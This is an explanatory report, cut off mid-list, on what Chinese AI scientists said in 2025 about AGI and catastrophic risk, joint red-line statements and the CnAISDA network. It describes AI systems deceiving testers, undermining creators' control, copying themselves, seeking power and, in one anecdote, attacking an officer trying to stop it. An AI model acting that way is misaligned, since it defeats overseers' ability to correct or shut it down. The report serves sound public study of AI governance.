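# What Chinese scientists said in public about catastrophic and AGI risk in 2025

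## The speakers, their posts and what they had said before 2025

During 2025 several of China's best-known artificial intelligence (AI) scientists and policy scholars publicly warned that advanced AI could deceive people or escape human control. Some called for limits that no system may cross. The most prominent were the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, the AI researcher Zeng Yi, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, who runs a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai. By the end of 2024 Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Xue had already signed joint statements with foreign scientists about catastrophic risk from AI, and Zhou had co-written a paper on making AI safety keep pace with capability.

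### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some speakers use "AGI" more loosely. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and chief scientist of the company Zhipu AI, told a Paris audience in February 2025 that AGI means teaching machines to think like humans. He split it into five levels, from pretraining language models to consciousness, and put current systems between the second (alignment and reasoning) and the third (self-learning), according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Because Tang's scale includes current systems, a speaker who uses "AGI" this way is not necessarily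 predicting a dramatic change.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Deception means that an AI system causes people to believe something false in a way that serves its own goal. It makes loss of control more likely because people cannot correct a fault they don't see. A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system may reach, and a yellow line is an early-warning threshold below it.

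The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security", as Stanford University's DigiChina explained in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). For instance, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require *anquan* assessments that mostly look for politically sensitive content, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of such content rather than a runaway system.

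### Builders, researchers and advisers

Yao has the greatest scientific standing of the five. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2000, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and has headed Tsinghua's new College of AI since April 2024, according to *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, his CV from the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. He made his name in the theory of cryptography and quantum computing, but his former students founded AI companies such as Megvii and Pony.ai, as TIME noted in *Andrew Yao* (2024). Xi Jinping wrote to him in 2024 to praise his "unwavering dedication", the South China Morning Post reported. That standing probably gives him more room than most to say alarming things. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly Shanghai event backed by the central government, that people now knew how to make "a new species" far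 stronger than themselves and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", as quoted by Singer and colleagues.

Zhang was a Microsoft executive for 16 years and president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, from 2014 to 2019, according to *Ya-Qin Zhang*, his staff page at Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He then became the institute's founding dean. In March 2024 he told the China Development Forum in Beijing that the risk from AI models was still manageable but would grow quickly once AI moved from information into physical and biological systems, as Yicai reported in *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*.

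Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on brain-inspired AI, and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. His speaker page for the Singapore Conference on AI, SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), also lists him as a member of China's national AI governance committee and the United Nations (UN) advisory body on AI. The Beijing institute appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models, according to Singer and colleagues, though it serves the municipality rather than the country.

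Xue, a public policy scholar, is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and its Institute for AI International Governance. He is also an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. In a 2024 article in *Science*, he, Yao and foreign scientists warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

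Zhou spent 15 years at IBM, according to TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026), and later directed AI research at the online retailer JD.com. He has headed Shanghai AI Laboratory since July 2024, according to MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory. His teams there release open-source models, including the InternVL family, which handles images as well as text, and study the dangers of such models. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), by Yang, Lu and colleagues including Zhou, proposed that AI safety should advance at the same pace as AI capability, which would make a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Because his laboratory works on both, Zhou has a stake in his argument that they can advance together.

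Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is also at Tsinghua. She leads its Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Zhou is a chair professor at Tsinghua, according to TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*. Zeng is the only one of the six without a Tsinghua post, so the group is a good deal narrower than their titles suggest.

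### Warnings in 2023 and 2024

Zeng signed two open letters in 2023, both cited in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. In March he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in giant AI experiments. In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both texts came from American organisations, so they are only weak evidence of how Zeng himself would describe the risks.

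In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In a March 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants".

The other scientists mostly spoke through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and foreign scientists. Yao and Zhang convened the first one at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell's research centre, CHAI, published the joint statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wrote that future systems might escape human control altogether, and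 that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold. They also asked them to define red lines, without specifying any themselves, and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

They did so at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the signatories gave a list, which they called non-exhaustive, of what no AI system should do:

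- Autonomous replication or improvement: copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power seeking: act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: substantially raise anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
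- Cyberattacks: be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that lead to serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- Deception: be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines.

The deception line is much narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. A model that regularly fools its testers about whether it can copy itself crosses the line, but a chatbot that lies to a customer does not. The self-copying line is easier to check than the power-seeking line, because testers can see whether a model has copied itself, while the word "unduly" leaves most of the power-seeking line to judgment. The signatories recognised that much of the testing still had to be invented. They asked for methods to make the lines measurable before systems came near them, and they wanted developers to carry the burden of proof.

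The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, co-hosted the meeting. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers did not name any of the officials, so this is weak evidence of government approval.

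In Venice in September 2024, the group added yellow lines, or early-warning thresholds. Gardels reproduced the recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low. States could require independent experts to approve the case before further training or release. The signatories also wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together and, in the longer term, set standards for verification.

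Yao, Zhang and Zeng signed all three statements, and Xue and Fu signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to the list that IDAIS keeps. Zhou signed none of them. But Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao of his laboratory, both co-authors of the 45-degree paper, signed in Venice. (The series went on to Shanghai in July 2025, where the participants issued the Shanghai Consensus, and to London in 2026.)

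People who sign a joint statement would not necessarily make the same demand on their own. In Beijing, for example, Zhang and the other signatories called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Two weeks later, speaking for himself at the China Development Forum, he asked developers to put 10 percent of their funds into studying risk. The joint demand was about three times as large, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

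### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In November 2023 the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. China had no counterpart and was not a member of the network of ten governments' institutes that first met a year later. Singer and colleagues trace the Chinese effort to a BAAI conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists liked the idea of a national institute, and to a Communist Party plenum the next month, which set the goal of an AI safety supervision system. Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the UN about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Chinese name of the eventual official body has the same meaning.

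Fu spoke about that body on 10 February 2025, the day before its formal launch, on a panel in Paris with Bengio. Asked why China had no safety institute, she answered that it had set up an equivalent with government support, and had chosen a network over a single institute so that everyone could take part. This account comes from *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by her own centre, the Center for International Security and Strategy. She described three Chinese concerns: the risks of present applications, which regulators already handle; the risks of the technology's further development, including AGI; and geopolitical interference. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt in 2019 that the United States and China could keep AI under control if they worked together with everyone else. If countries turned advanced AI on each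 other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Fu thus tied loss of control largely to rivalry between states, whereas Yao and Zeng had stressed how far AI might outgrow people.

Fu also disagreed with Bengio about open-source AI, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. As the BBC reported in *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she argued that openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". Bengio replied that it also lets criminals misuse the technology. Fu's position suits China, since many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese, though Bengio conceded that safety problems are easier to spot in the Chinese assistant DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

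The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched on 11 February, at a side event that Xue's institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised at the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue presented the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent China in talks with the other institutes. Yao, who had spoken of elimination seven months earlier, talked only about DeepSeek's low-cost models, "risks and challenges" and the need for cooperation. In the Institute for AI International Governance's report of the event, only two foreign guests, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank, explicitly mention losing control. The document that CnAISDA handed out was blunter than its founders' speeches. In it, the association called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning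 thresholds for systems that might endanger humanity on a "catastrophic or existential" scale, which is close to the language used in Venice.

Some later sources give June 2025 as the founding date. The April 2026 version of the MIRI memo does so, though the October version gives February 2025. The Carnegie study came out in June, which may explain the mistake.

DigiChina counted eight member institutions in CnAISDA: Tsinghua and Peking universities, Zeng's Institute of Automation, Zhou's laboratory, Yao's Shanghai institute, BAAI and two think tanks under the industry ministry. Zeng's Beijing safety institute is not a member. Some members test models, but CnAISDA itself does not, and Singer and colleagues found no staff, research team or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. An attendee writing in Geopolitechs'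 *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* called CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat and doubted that it would evaluate models any time soon. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

CnAISDA's tie to the government was unclear at the start. Fu and the organisers both claimed state support, but *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, described public endorsement by government representatives as still pending in early 2025. Officials did not publicly endorse the network until WAIC that July. Singer and colleagues find the claim of support credible and suggest that it may have come from China's macroeconomic planning agency. They also think that the government's main motive was probably a seat in international discussions, and that the experts worry more about catastrophe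 than the government does. If they are right, the founding of CnAISDA is good evidence of these scholars' influence but much weaker evidence of what China's leaders feared. The network was still active in July 2026, when it organised a closed-door session at WAIC on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, according to the Institute for AI International Governance.

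## What each scientist said in speeches and interviews

The scientists gave most of their individual warnings between June and November 2025, including several at WAIC in Shanghai on 26 July. Yao was the most alarmed of the five and Zhang the calmest. Only Zeng argued in his own words for slowing down.

### Andrew Yao

Yao gave his bluntest warning of the year in June. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said, and he asked for attention to "existential risks". The South China Morning Post reported the remarks on 24 June, and MIRI quotes them. The Shanghai Consensus, which he signed a month later, is worded less strongly. It refers to evidence that future systems "may" deceive people and escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on WAIC.

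At WAIC he sat on a main-forum panel with Zhou, Stuart Russell and others, and he gave an interview to Yicai. According to Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he argued that AGI is arriving faster than people expected and will bring many commercial uses. He said this makes safety more important, because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of ordinary algorithm design.

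In Yao's own field, such a guarantee is a mathematical proof. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting algorithm puts every possible list in order, and can put an upper limit on the number of steps it takes. A cryptographer can often prove that anyone who could break a code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. Both proofs need an exact statement of what the program should do and a design simple enough to reason about. Large AI models have neither, because nobody writes their rules by hand, and training instead adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody has a precise definition of "does not deceive" from which a proof could start.

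Without a proof, developers have only testing, which gives much weaker assurance. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar requests. A service with a million requests a day could still fail nearly 300 times a day. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that deceives people could pass the tests, which probably connects Yao's June and July remarks, though the link is an inference.

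A missing proof of safety isn't evidence of danger, and nobody can prove a new drug or most commercial software safe either. The argument is better read as a reason for more research, and for extra caution about systems whose failures people can't undo. Yao seems to have meant it that way. GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025), which uses his Chinese name, quotes him calling safety governance "long-term, systematic and theoretical work".

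He spoke more cautiously about loss of control in July than in June. He attributed to "several experts" the view that AI might become smarter than people and hard to control, and he added that people everywhere could live better if governance worked. Song and Chen (2025) reported in *全球专家论道AI* that he also worried that a few countries and companies hold most of the technology, and that he wanted the benefits to reach everyone. These comments were milder than his 2024 remark about elimination, which he also made at WAIC, so the venue can't explain the difference.

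### Zhang Ya-Qin

On 30 September Zhang held a public dialogue with Zhu Min, a former deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund, before students and alumni in Beijing. He forecast that AGI would arrive in three steps, with "informational" intelligence in about 4 years, "physical" in 10 and "biological" in 15 to 20, according to Tsinghua University PBC School of Finance's *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025). Counted from 2025, those dates are roughly 2029, 2035 and 2040 to 2045.

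The earlier essay *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"; Zhang, 2024) explains the terms. In that essay, physical intelligence covers driverless cars, robots, factories and power grids, and biological intelligence means connecting large models to brains and living bodies. Zhang gave a speech with nearly the same title on 6 June 2025 at the Taihu Dialogue forum on AI for science, according to the Institute for AI Industry Research.

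Zhang and Zhu said little about catastrophe in their dialogue. Zhang said he was confident that people could control AI because they define its algorithms, and pointed to three industrial revolutions whose long-term effects were mostly good. He did not rank the risks. He proposed that human values should steer AI, in a partnership he called "AI+HI" (HI for human intelligence). He and Zhu agreed that AI is developing far faster than humans evolve, and that bringing the two into line is a critical problem.

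Steam engines and computers caused accidents and unemployment, but they couldn't make their own plans, so Zhang's historical argument is weak evidence that people can control a machine that can. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the statement he signed in 2023, which said that AI might pose an existential risk within decades. Perhaps he thinks AI is controllable provided people take precautions. In March 2024 he had said that risk would grow quickly once AI moved into physical and biological systems. On his new timetable, the worst of that risk would begin around 2035.

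### Xue Lan

Xue spoke much more about institutions than about the technology. In January 2025 he co-wrote an article in *Nature* on how to sustain scientific collaboration as relations between the United States and China worsen. In February he presented CnAISDA to foreign safety institutes as a partner for talks. In April he attended a conference in Singapore where researchers from rival countries and companies agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. He and Zhang were on the expert committee that drafted the list, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025).

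The document came out in May, three months after the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Xue called it "a promising sign that the global community is coming together" in a time of "geopolitical fragmentation" (quoted in Davies, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, Euronews). His main argument was that rivals had just managed to agree on research, which showed they could cooperate on safety.

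Max Tegmark, who also contributed to the document, explained to Davies why rivals might want to cooperate on safety. He said governments don't want "nuclear blow-ups" in opposing countries, and companies can discuss safety without giving away their trade secrets. A display box in the Euronews article attributes the nuclear remark to Xue, but the body of the article shows that Tegmark made it.

Agreeing on a research list is the easy part of cooperation because it doesn't require anyone to stop building anything. Xue seems to recognise this. According to MIRI, he said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that the many existing regional and bilateral AI agreements were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

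### Zeng Yi

In February 2025, Zeng said that AI was advancing rapidly but that people were "still far from achieving true scientific AI and artificial general intelligence" (China Daily, *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI*). He later backed a call to halt the development of superintelligence.

He can welcome AGI and still oppose superintelligence partly because he defines them very differently. He explained the terms to Peng Fei, a commentator at the party newspaper People's Daily, in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He said AGI is an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has broad uses. Superintelligence, he said, would surpass people in every respect and be a "life-like entity" with its own consciousness, and people would probably not understand many of its thoughts.

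He also doesn't think a system has to be very intelligent to be dangerous. In a lecture on 5 November at Yenching Academy, a graduate college of Peking University, he said that today's AI processes information without understanding it, yet current systems "already pose substantive threats to humanity", according to Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025). He imagined an AI that is ordered to finish a hard computation "regardless of cost" and gets rid of humans so that it can have all the computers. He then described what he called a true military case, in which an AI ordered to eliminate targets at all costs classed the officer trying to stop it as an obstruction and tried to attack him. He gave no source, and the story closely resembles one that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and later called a thought experiment, so it shouldn't count as evidence.

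The best reason to think his positions are consistent is that safety work may take so long. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he told the UN Security Council in 2023 that giving superintelligence practical reasons to protect people "may take decades". If so, a distant danger can still be urgent, because developers might build superintelligence before anyone finishes the safeguards.

Zeng's emphasis on consciousness fits less well, because an AI could seize every computer to finish a calculation without being aware of anything. His case for caution would be stronger if he left consciousness out, but it would then cover AGI as well.

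In the People's Daily interview, Zeng was optimistic that developers could handle ordinary problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation through repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation. But he expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main current method of giving AI human values, to fail for superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. One plausible reason it would fail is that people can't reliably rate what they don't understand. Zeng would prefer an AI that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself to one that only follows external rules.

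In his lecture he used ants to illustrate the same hope. He said that when asked about ants, a chatbot lists ways people can use them, such as for medicine or feed. He asked his audience whether people, with all their power over ants, had ever thought of protecting them. He had already compared humanity's position to that of ants in his March 2024 interview.

If Yao is right that intelligent models will deceive people, it would be hard to tell an AI that has become altruistic from one that only pretends to be. Zeng's more practical proposals avoid this problem: never weaken safeguards to gain capability, set up an effective international institution, and place the greatest responsibility on the countries with the most advanced AI. He also thought it better to "slow down a bit" than to end up in an irreversible situation, a much softer position than calling for a prohibition. By April 2026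 he was blunter, telling the Sanders panel that there was neither scientific evidence nor "a practical way" to keep superintelligence safe enough.

### Zhou Bowen

Zhou gave the most technical of the 2025 speeches, a keynote to WAIC's Scientific Frontier session in Shanghai's Xuhui district on 26 July. He based it on the AI-45° Law, which he had first presented at WAIC a year earlier. In his account, the main danger is that safety work falls behind capability work.

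The law's 45-degree slope means that every gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety, but nobody has a common unit for the two. If a model's score on a mathematics test doubles while its rate of harmful answers falls by a tenth, the law gives no way to judge whether safety has kept up. And if safety is already behind, as Zhou often says, equal gains leave the gap unchanged. Safety would have to grow faster than capability for a while to catch up.

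The 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues sorts the methods involved into three layers. In the bottom layer, developers get a model roughly aligned with what people want, for instance by training it on good examples. In the middle layer, they add ways to intervene in the system and correct it. In the top layer, the system reflects on its own actions and values. Logogram, which examines the scheme in detail in its newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, finds some of the sorting odd because very similar training methods end up in different layers. Several entries, such as the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, are also research goals rather than methods anyone can use yet.

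At WAIC Zhou added a scale from L1 to L5 that pairs grades of AGI with safety standards. In Concordia AI's example, an L4 system, or "Architect", can exceed 99 percent of human experts in many domains, and to be safe it should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities". That presumably means it can examine and correct its own conduct as it develops. This makes some sense, because if only one expert in a hundred can match the system, very few people can check its work, and it has to do some of the checking itself.

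Examiners can test one half of L4 by comparing a system with human experts. The other half is self-reflection, and they have no agreed way to measure whether it is honest. Yao's warning about deception puts that honesty in doubt.

Zhou also argued for a shift from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", which means building safety in from the start instead of adding protections to a finished system. According to Song and Chen, he compared this on the WAIC main forum to the human immune system, which protects the body from within, unlike an external firewall. He added that the safety of each system depends on the safety of the group, and called for a global governance framework.

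His main example is SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model that handles images as well as text. His laboratory posted the SafeWork-R1 paper on 24 July, two days before his speech, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The developers say its training gives it "intrinsic safety reasoning and self-reflection abilities". Logogram is sceptical, because researchers who talk of safety by design usually mean a different kind of system, which is easier to interpret or has mathematical guarantees. SafeWork-R1's developers first trained it on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, then used reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Other leading developers train their reasoning models in much the same way.

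Rewarding safe reasoning during training is different from filtering a finished model's answers. But it is still a change in what developers reward, and so far the model falls short of Zhou's slogan. A related project, SafeWork-V1, comes closer to the guarantees that Yao says are missing. It explores formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, but it applies the proofs to code that AI agents write and not to the agents themselves.

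### Other speakers

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the most surprising warning at WAIC. He is a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public, and in April he had given the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, a lecture, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. His keynote divided the history of AI into four stages. He said that today's deep learning is the third and that the fourth will bring AGI, with machines that pursue the goals people give them.

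One of his slides dealt with safety. He said AI already shows some capacity to improve itself, and once it runs its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". This is the old worry about recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a system builds a better successor until people can't keep up. He added that countries and companies that rush to deploy AI gain only a temporary advantage and weaken human oversight. The official summary of the Politburo's April session doesn't mention AGI, so there is no good evidence on whether the Politburo heard the same warning.

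Yu Xiaohui heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that tests models and helps write standards. At the WAIC session that CnAISDA organised, he warned that advanced AI could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* found no discussion of such weapons in CAICT's long safety report that November. CAICT also rated AGI-related loss of control a "medium-low" priority, judging it very severe but unlikely in the near term.

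Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI, signed the 2023 call for a pause in giant AI experiments. In a mid-2025 interview he preferred speeding up defences, saying that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He has long expected AGI around 2045, which would leave time to build defences. Logogram points out that BAAI has not produced much safety research, so Huang's preference doesn't seem to have had much effect on where resources go.

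Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, was pessimistic about AI's effect on society when he spoke at the World Internet Conference in November. The headline of Mo and Goh's Reuters report, *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity*, summarizes his view. This worry differs from loss of control, since AI could upend a society while doing exactly what its owners want.

### Where they agree and differ

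| Speaker | Timing | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | AGI sooner than expected | Deception, then loss of control | Theoretical research and global governance |
| Zhang | About 4, 10 and 15–20 years for three kinds of AGI | None singled out | Human values to steer AI |
| Xue | No date | Little said; divisions between states | Shared research and stronger agreements |
| Zeng | AGI still far off | Orders taken too literally now; superintelligence later | Slow down, build moral AI, set up a global body |
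| Zhou | Five levels without dates | Safety falling behind capability | Safety built in from the start |
| Huang | AGI around 2045 | AI far faster and broader than people | Stronger defences |

A speaker's AGI timeline is a poor guide to how worried he is. Zhang gave the earliest date and was the most confident, while Zeng thought AGI was far off and wanted to slow down. The speakers differ more over whether safety research can keep up. Zhou and Huang think it can with enough effort, but Zeng doubts it can keep up with superintelligence. Yao's argument about guarantees is compatible with both views.

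Nearly all of these scientists said that people should stay in control of AI and that countries should cooperate, but this is weak evidence of what they privately think. Premier Li Qiang made both points when he opened WAIC, according to Concordia AI, and experts in China generally avoid contradicting the party line. Specific claims that no official had made first, such as Yao's about deception or Zheng's about AI running its own training, are better evidence of the scientists' own views.

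## Joint statements, red lines and the tests behind them

Yao, Zhang and Xue signed three joint statements about advanced AI in 2025. Zeng signed two of them, and Zhou apparently signed none. A signature shows that a person was willing to put his name to a text that a group had negotiated, though he might not have chosen those words. A missing signature shows even less, since people miss meetings and ignore petitions for many reasons.

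The demands became more drastic over the year, from verifiable red lines in July to a prohibition on superintelligence in October, though different organisers wrote the texts. The usefulness of red lines depends on the quality of the tests for them, and Zhou's laboratory published results from such tests in July.

### The Shanghai Consensus

The fourth IDAIS meeting was held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, ending the day before WAIC opened. Zhou's laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute helped host it. The main subject was deception, which had been one of five red lines at the Beijing meeting the year before. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

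According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the statement supports the claim with several examples and case studies. One clear case is enough to prove that a system can undermine its developers (capability). Proving by example that it tends to do so (propensity) is harder, because a few striking cases don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The organisers call the evidence "emerging".

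The signatories demanded that developers of advanced models be required to evaluate them rigorously, let testers attack them to find faults, and monitor them before and after release. They also demanded that countries agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards, and that researchers work on systems that are safe by design.

Much of this repeats the 2024 Venice statement, which already included safety cases, outside experts and an international body. The main new element is the claim about present-day systems, since the 2023 signatories had written about what future systems might do. The demand for safety by design is also more prominent than before. It closely matches the argument for "making safe AI" that Zhou presented at WAIC a day after the meeting, though there is no evidence of who influenced whom.

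IDAIS lists 32 signatories, including Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu Ying. Zhou took part in the meeting but isn't on the list, although two researchers from his laboratory, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, are. Zeng, who had signed all three earlier statements, isn't on it either. IDAIS gives no reason for either absence. Zeng signed another call for red lines two months later, so he probably still supported them.

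Two signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for CAICT, which still gave loss of control a fairly low priority that November. A staff member's signature therefore doesn't reliably show the institution's position.

In 2026 Yao and Zhang signed the next IDAIS statement, the London Declaration, after discussions about preventing large-scale harm from AI-enabled attacks, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

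### From a research agenda to a prohibition

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, the research agenda that Xue and Zhang helped to draft, is the mildest of the year's joint texts. It covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release, and it also stresses technical red lines or "risk thresholds". Xue and Zhang probably had more influence over its wording than most signatories have over a petition's.

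Organisers launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The signatories asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng appear on the campaign's site, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Zhou isn't among the names shown, but the site shows only some of the more than 300.

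The signatories didn't commit to any particular red line. The organisers offer examples, such as bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that people can't immediately shut down. But they leave the choice to scientists and diplomats, and warn that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views. This vagueness presumably made the call easier to sign. By mid-2026 the organisers had held six workshops in five countries and were still looking for opportunities in the diplomatic calendar, so an enforceable agreement by the deadline looks very unlikely.

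Zeng seems to have seen the problem. He wrote on the campaign's site that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting", an idea from the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming. He returned to this idea at the April 2026 panel with Bernie Sanders and asked for technically feasible measures, since people already know about the danger. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

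The most drastic text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, came out on 22 October. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". By mid-2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures.

The evidence on who signed varies in quality. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter named as signatories Yao and Peng Zhang, a company executive who is apparently the head of Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Zhang Ya-Qin had signed. Zeng told the Sanders panel, which included Xue, that they had both joined the statement, so the evidence for Xue is a colleague's word. None of these sources mentions Zhou.

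The October prohibition covers a level of general ability, whatever a system does with it, while a red line forbids specific behaviours or abilities. If a model outperformed every expert in every field but obeyed its operators and refused all harmful requests, the prohibition would apply to it and a red line on behaviour wouldn't. A small model that copies itself to another server without permission crosses a red line but isn't covered by the prohibition. The two approaches overlap when a red line covers an ability. The Beijing red lines, for example, rule out systems able to carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, and a superintelligence would almost certainly have that ability.

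Red lines would fail if testers missed a crossing, while a prohibition would fail if nobody recognised superintelligence until after someone had built it, so governments would have to stop development based on a forecast. The signatories of the prohibition statement also didn't define how broad the scientific consensus must be, or which country's public has to agree. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That fits the conditional wording, but a prohibition whose conditions nobody knows how to meet would in practice work much like a ban.

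Zeng told the Sanders panel that AI that is provably 100 percent safe may be impossible because of results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, which might make the safety condition especially hard to meet. This argument is weaker than it sounds. Turing showed that no single method can predict what every possible program will do, but programmers can still prove things about particular programs. The statement also requires a scientific consensus, which people often reach without a proof. Zeng concluded only that researchers should "maximize the level of safety" before going further.

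### Turning a principle into a red line

Zeng had already tried to put red lines on a firmer footing. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, describe the Beijing list as "somewhat ad hoc", although Zeng had signed it. They start from a model of how AI could cause an existential disaster. Some event triggers a fault, the AI fails and begins to harm people, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. People can intervene at each stage by removing likely triggers, catching failures quickly or slowing the spread. From this the paper derives four red lines and admits that each needs more work:

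- Oversight: an AI must not be able to bypass or mislead the people who supervise it. Someone still has to define the "critical decisions" that people must keep.
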